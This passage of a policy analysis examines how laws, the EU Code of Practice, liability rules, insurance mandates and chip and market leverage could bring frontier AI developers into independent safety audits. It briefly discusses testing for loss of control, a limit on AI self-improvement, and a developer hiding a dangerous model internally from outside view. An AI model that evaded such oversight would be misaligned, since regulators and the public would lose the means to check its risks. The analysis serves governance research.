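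Public disclosure may put more pressure on an outsider. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must file a statement of who owns and runs it before it develops or offers a frontier model in Illinois. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so people can ask why E is missing if it hasn't.

A state law can affect developers everywhere because they do not train a separate model for each state. Lawfare objects that state rules on training can therefore amount to legislating for the rest of the country. If courts agreed, they could strike down the rules that do most to widen participation. The Illinois law lets a developer comply with an equivalent federal law instead, if that law also requires independent audits.

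### The EU's duties apply to signatories and non-signatories

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, and a voluntary Code of Practice provides one way to meet them. The strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers of these models must assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

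The Code, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A signatory can follow the Code to show that it complies with the Act. A developer that has not signed has the same legal duties but must prove its compliance another way, and it can expect more questions from the European Commission.

The first list of signatories, in August 2025, divided the main developers as follows:

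- **Signed the whole Code:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral.
- **Signed only the safety and security chapter:** xAI, now SpaceXAI.
- **Did not sign:** Meta, which refused publicly, and the leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba.

This arrangement leaves an outsider with much less to gain by refusing. Meta gave up a simpler way of proving compliance but must still comply with the law. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or almost $2 billion for a company with revenue of $65 billion.

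The Code's safety chapter generally calls for outside evaluators to test the riskiest models, but a developer that hasn't signed the Code can argue that its own tests are enough. The Act can therefore require every developer to control its risks and still leave some without an outside verifier.

### California's reward became smaller

California chose to encourage audits without requiring them. SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). By 1 January 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for recognising Independent Verification Organizations, which developers can choose to hire. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI system, the developer's audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

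Earlier drafts of SB 813 offered developers much more legal protection. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes one that gave developers of certified systems immunity from civil claims. A later draft would have made courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. The legislature dropped both ideas, along with a condition that the bill would take effect only if AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors, became law.

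Suppose a developer faces a possible $1 billion claim and has a 20% chance of losing. Immunity would be worth $200 million to it, while an audit that only lowered its chance of losing to 18% would be worth $20 million. If the developer puts the full burden of an audit at $50 million, including the risk to its secrets, it would accept an audit in exchange for immunity but not for the smaller reduction in risk.

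But immunity would also remove much of the developer's financial incentive to prevent the harm. The final law brings in fewer developers but keeps that incentive. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei goes further and argues that even full compliance with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability. That conflicts with Fathom's case for voluntary verification, which relies partly on companies joining for "legal clarity".

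Legal rewards also appeal least to developers with few assets. A start-up with $10 million in assets could not pay a $1 billion claim, so by the same calculation immunity would be worth at most $2 million to it.

Competition for staff can reward responsible practices without any law. Amodei says that when candidates choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This could help audits spread, but the only evidence is his own account. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices to seem a good fit.

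### The case for compulsion

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explained that Anthropic had concentrated on transparency laws because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take. Rules written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He now thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules on frontier models, somewhat like those governments apply to aircraft.

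In June he proposed compulsory outside testing of models above a computing threshold. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's release if the risks were unacceptable.

In November he proposed five principles that go further, as Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describe them:

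1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess a new frontier model when it began training it and when it began using it internally, as well as before release. It would also disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed private bodies would test frontier models. The government could block training and internal use as well as release, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.
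3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to give them roughly the access of an employee.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** The authority in charge could extend the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a company used a much more capable model to improve its successor.
5. **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Authorities could stop the training or release of a model whose safety and security fell short of the standard for its level of capability.

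The power to block training would change E's position the most. If the government could block only releases, E could refuse every test and keep using a dangerous model inside the company, where outsiders can see least. Under the November proposal, E would risk losing the model altogether.

Amodei's main argument for compulsion is that "the defection of one company" can endanger the public even if all the others are careful. This argument is strong when the concern is serious misuse or when the aim is to limit the pace of development, because one outsider can undo the others' work. It is weaker for accidents, because voluntary audits of A to D still provide most of the benefit.

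Requiring participation also helps with the catastrophic dangers that customers will not pay to prevent. Even Fathom does not want participation to be optional for these dangers.

A federal law like this faces political obstacles. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation they passed. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful and said that some Republicans may now be willing to work on AI safety.

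Such a law could also reduce participation if it cancelled stronger state rules. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Anthropic's legislative framework from June would let a federal law override state rules only on the safety functions that law covers. Depending on its wording, a weak federal testing rule could replace a compulsory audit in Illinois.

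### Delay, foreign rivals and incumbents

David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, objects that an American regulator would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". He also says it would handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt the same limits. He accuses Amodei of seeking rules that only Anthropic could easily meet.

The worry about queues is reasonable. Suppose five developers each want to release four frontier models a year and the regulator can test only 16 a year. After one year, four models are waiting, which is three months of testing. After two years, the backlog is six months. A voluntary scheme avoids this because a developer can release its model without waiting for the verifier.

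A deadline would limit the delay, but some models would be released before testing was complete. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) criticises a proposal for compulsory federal evaluation for this reason. Under the proposal, the evaluator could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed the deadline. On the figures above, four of the 20 models would reach the public without a completed test. The remedy is more testers, since a quarter more capacity would be enough to test each year's models on time. With about five frontier companies to cover, this does not seem impossibly expensive, although qualified people are scarce.

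The objection about foreign rivals is harder to answer, since American developers would lose part of their lead if only they had to wait. Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with strong controls on chip exports and better protection against theft. He also wants to stop Chinese companies from renting American computing power and to crack down on distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a better one. These steps might slow a foreign rival enough to make up for the wait, but they would not show whether its models were safe.

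Kahn adds that China already has stricter rules than the United States on some matters, such as labelling AI-generated content. This shows that China is willing to regulate AI, but a labelling rule does not slow the training of a frontier model. The objection is also much weaker against ordinary audits, which need not delay a release, than against limits on pace.

Accused of favouring incumbents, Amodei points out that the rules he supports usually exempt smaller companies or less capable models. These exemptions protect start-ups, but they also leave some developers outside the rules, such as a company earning $400 million that trains a frontier model without an audit. A rule based only on capability would close that gap but place a heavier burden on the smaller company. Governments could use that rule and pay for small developers' audits, which would cost public money but leave fewer gaps.

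Voluntary schemes can accept developers from any country, and their verifiers can revise a poor test without waiting for a legislature. These are good reasons to start voluntarily while the tests are still experimental, but a voluntary scheme can do little about a capable developer that keeps refusing to join.

### How a weak rule can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a rule that binds one company but not its business partner. A "generalist" builds a general-purpose model, and a "specialist" adapts it for a particular use, such as medical advice. They share the revenue, which in the simplest version depends only on how safe the final product is. Both can invest in safety, and each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both of them, with penalties strict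 enough that they obey.

If the generalist brings the product's safety to g and the specialist raises it to s, their payoffs are

generalist = δ × r × s − c₀ × g²

specialist = (1 − δ) × r × s − c₁ × (s − g)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the generalist's share of revenue, and c₀ and c₁ determine the costs of safety work. Suppose r is 4, the partners have agreed to split revenue equally, and c₀ and c₁ are both 1. Without regulation, each partner adds one unit of safety, so the product's safety is 2 and each partner gets 3.

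The table shows what happens under different rules.

| Minimum for the generalist | Minimum for the finished product | Final safety | Generalist gets | Specialist gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| None | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.20 | 0.64 |
| 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

In the second row, the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of 1.6, below the level the partners would have reached anyway. The generalist knows that the specialist must reach 1.6 even without help, so it saves money by doing no safety work. The specialist does all the work and stops at the legal minimum, which leaves the product less safe than it would have been without the rule.

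In the third row, the regulator sets suitable minimums for both partners. Safety improves, and both earn more than they did without regulation. Each would like the other to invest more but cannot force it to, and the law lets each rely on the other.

The model describes a supplier and its customer, so it does not show that auditing A to D makes their rival E less careful. It is more relevant if E sells an AI model to banks and hospitals, and the law requires only those customers to make their AI products safe. E could then leave more of the safety work to them. Regulating the users of AI is therefore a poor substitute for regulating an outside developer, particularly if the requirements are weak.

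The result also depends on customers paying more for a safer product and on the regulator being able to measure safety accurately. Neither condition holds very well for catastrophic risks. A stricter rule on the specialist alone would not necessarily backfire. With these numbers, a minimum of 2.2 would raise the product's safety to that level, although the generalist would leave the specialist with almost no profit.

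### Insurance as a compulsory club

A government could also require every frontier developer to insure against catastrophe. E would then have to satisfy an insurer before it could operate legally, even if no government inspector ever visited.

Insurance is useful because a company can cause far more damage than it can pay for. Suppose E has $10 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but E's expected loss is only $100 million. A precaution that halves the risk for $300 million a year would prevent $500 million in expected damage but save E only $50 million, so E has no financial reason to take it.

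If E had to insure the full $100 billion at a price that matched the risk, its premium would be about $1 billion. The precaution would cut the premium by $500 million, so E would gain by taking it. The insurer would also have reason to send engineers to check that E had taken it, to charge more if it hadn't, and to fund safety research that reduced future claims.

Trout warns that a badly designed insurance requirement could fail. Insurance reduces a company's reason to be careful (moral hazard), so the insurer must watch the company closely. If the insurer cannot tell whether E took the precaution, taking it will not lower E's premium. Insurers in other industries have sometimes charged too little in order to win customers, or encouraged companies to complete checklists rather than reduce risk.

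Trout therefore recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophes. One specialised insurer would cover the few major developers, ideally as a mutual owned by its policyholders. The law would bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the single company they insure, because E could otherwise insure itself through a subsidiary that did not scrutinise its risks.

Such a mutual would work much like a compulsory club. If A, B, C and D had to help pay for an accident at E, they would want to know how E contained its agents. With only one insurer, E also couldn't look for a more lenient one. But the mutual would give four competitors power over E's right to operate, and they might refuse to insure E to get rid of a rival if the law let them. Requiring them to accept E at a regulated price would prevent this, but they would lose much of their power to demand changes.

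Limits on cover would also weaken E's incentive to take precautions. If the most E could insure was $20 billion, the same precaution would cut its premium by only $100 million, and E would again have little reason to spend $300 million on it. Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base their prices on, either. And no payment could compensate people for a disaster that killed most of them, so a government would still need the power to stop the most dangerous work.

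### Contracts, chips and access to markets

Foreign developers that stay outside may care little about Illinois's fines or an American insurance rule, but some need American customers or equipment. The threat of losing these will persuade a developer to accept verification only if accepting it ends the threat. Similarly, the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions did not apply to countries that met its limits.

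American controls on advanced chips do not offer Chinese developers that choice, because they apply based on where a developer is, whatever checks it accepts. If DeepSeek let in embedded evaluators, it still could not freely buy the best American chips. The controls may keep it further behind, but they give it no reason to join a verification regime.

Amodei supports tightening these controls through three proposed bills, which Mowshowitz lists as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Amodei has also called for blocking Chinese companies from using data centres remotely. A government could instead let a foreign developer rent a limited number of chips if the developer accepted checks on how it used them. That would reward participation and give a verifier access to the cloud company's records. It would also help a rival, so a government that restricts chips for military reasons would probably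 refuse.

Cloud companies could put similar pressure on domestic outsiders by asking for an audit from anyone who rents more than, say, 10,000 advanced chips. Developers with their own data centres could ignore the rule, but those that depend on rented chips would find it very hard to refuse unless a cloud company abroad offered the same capacity without an audit.

Public buyers have banned developers more often than they have required audits. In early 2025, Australia, Taiwan and several American states barred DeepSeek from government devices, mainly because of data security concerns. A ban on a named company, like the chip controls, gives that company little reason to seek an audit. If government agencies could buy only from audited developers, any company willing to be audited could qualify.

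That rule's effect would depend on the developer's sales. If E earns $2 billion a year and a tenth comes from government contracts, refusing an audit could cost it $200 million a year. A foreign developer with no such contracts would lose nothing. If it also gives its model away, it has few sales of any kind to lose, although a government could still forbid agencies and their contractors from using the model.

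Denying a whole country access to participants' models is riskier. In June 2026, the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. According to a Financial Times report that Kahn summarises, the restriction helped prompt a British review of how losing access to frontier models would affect the country. Britain also has a £1.1 billion AI hardware plan and a £500 million fund for domestic AI. Threatening to cut countries off can therefore encourage them to support their own developers, which may then be outside the regime.
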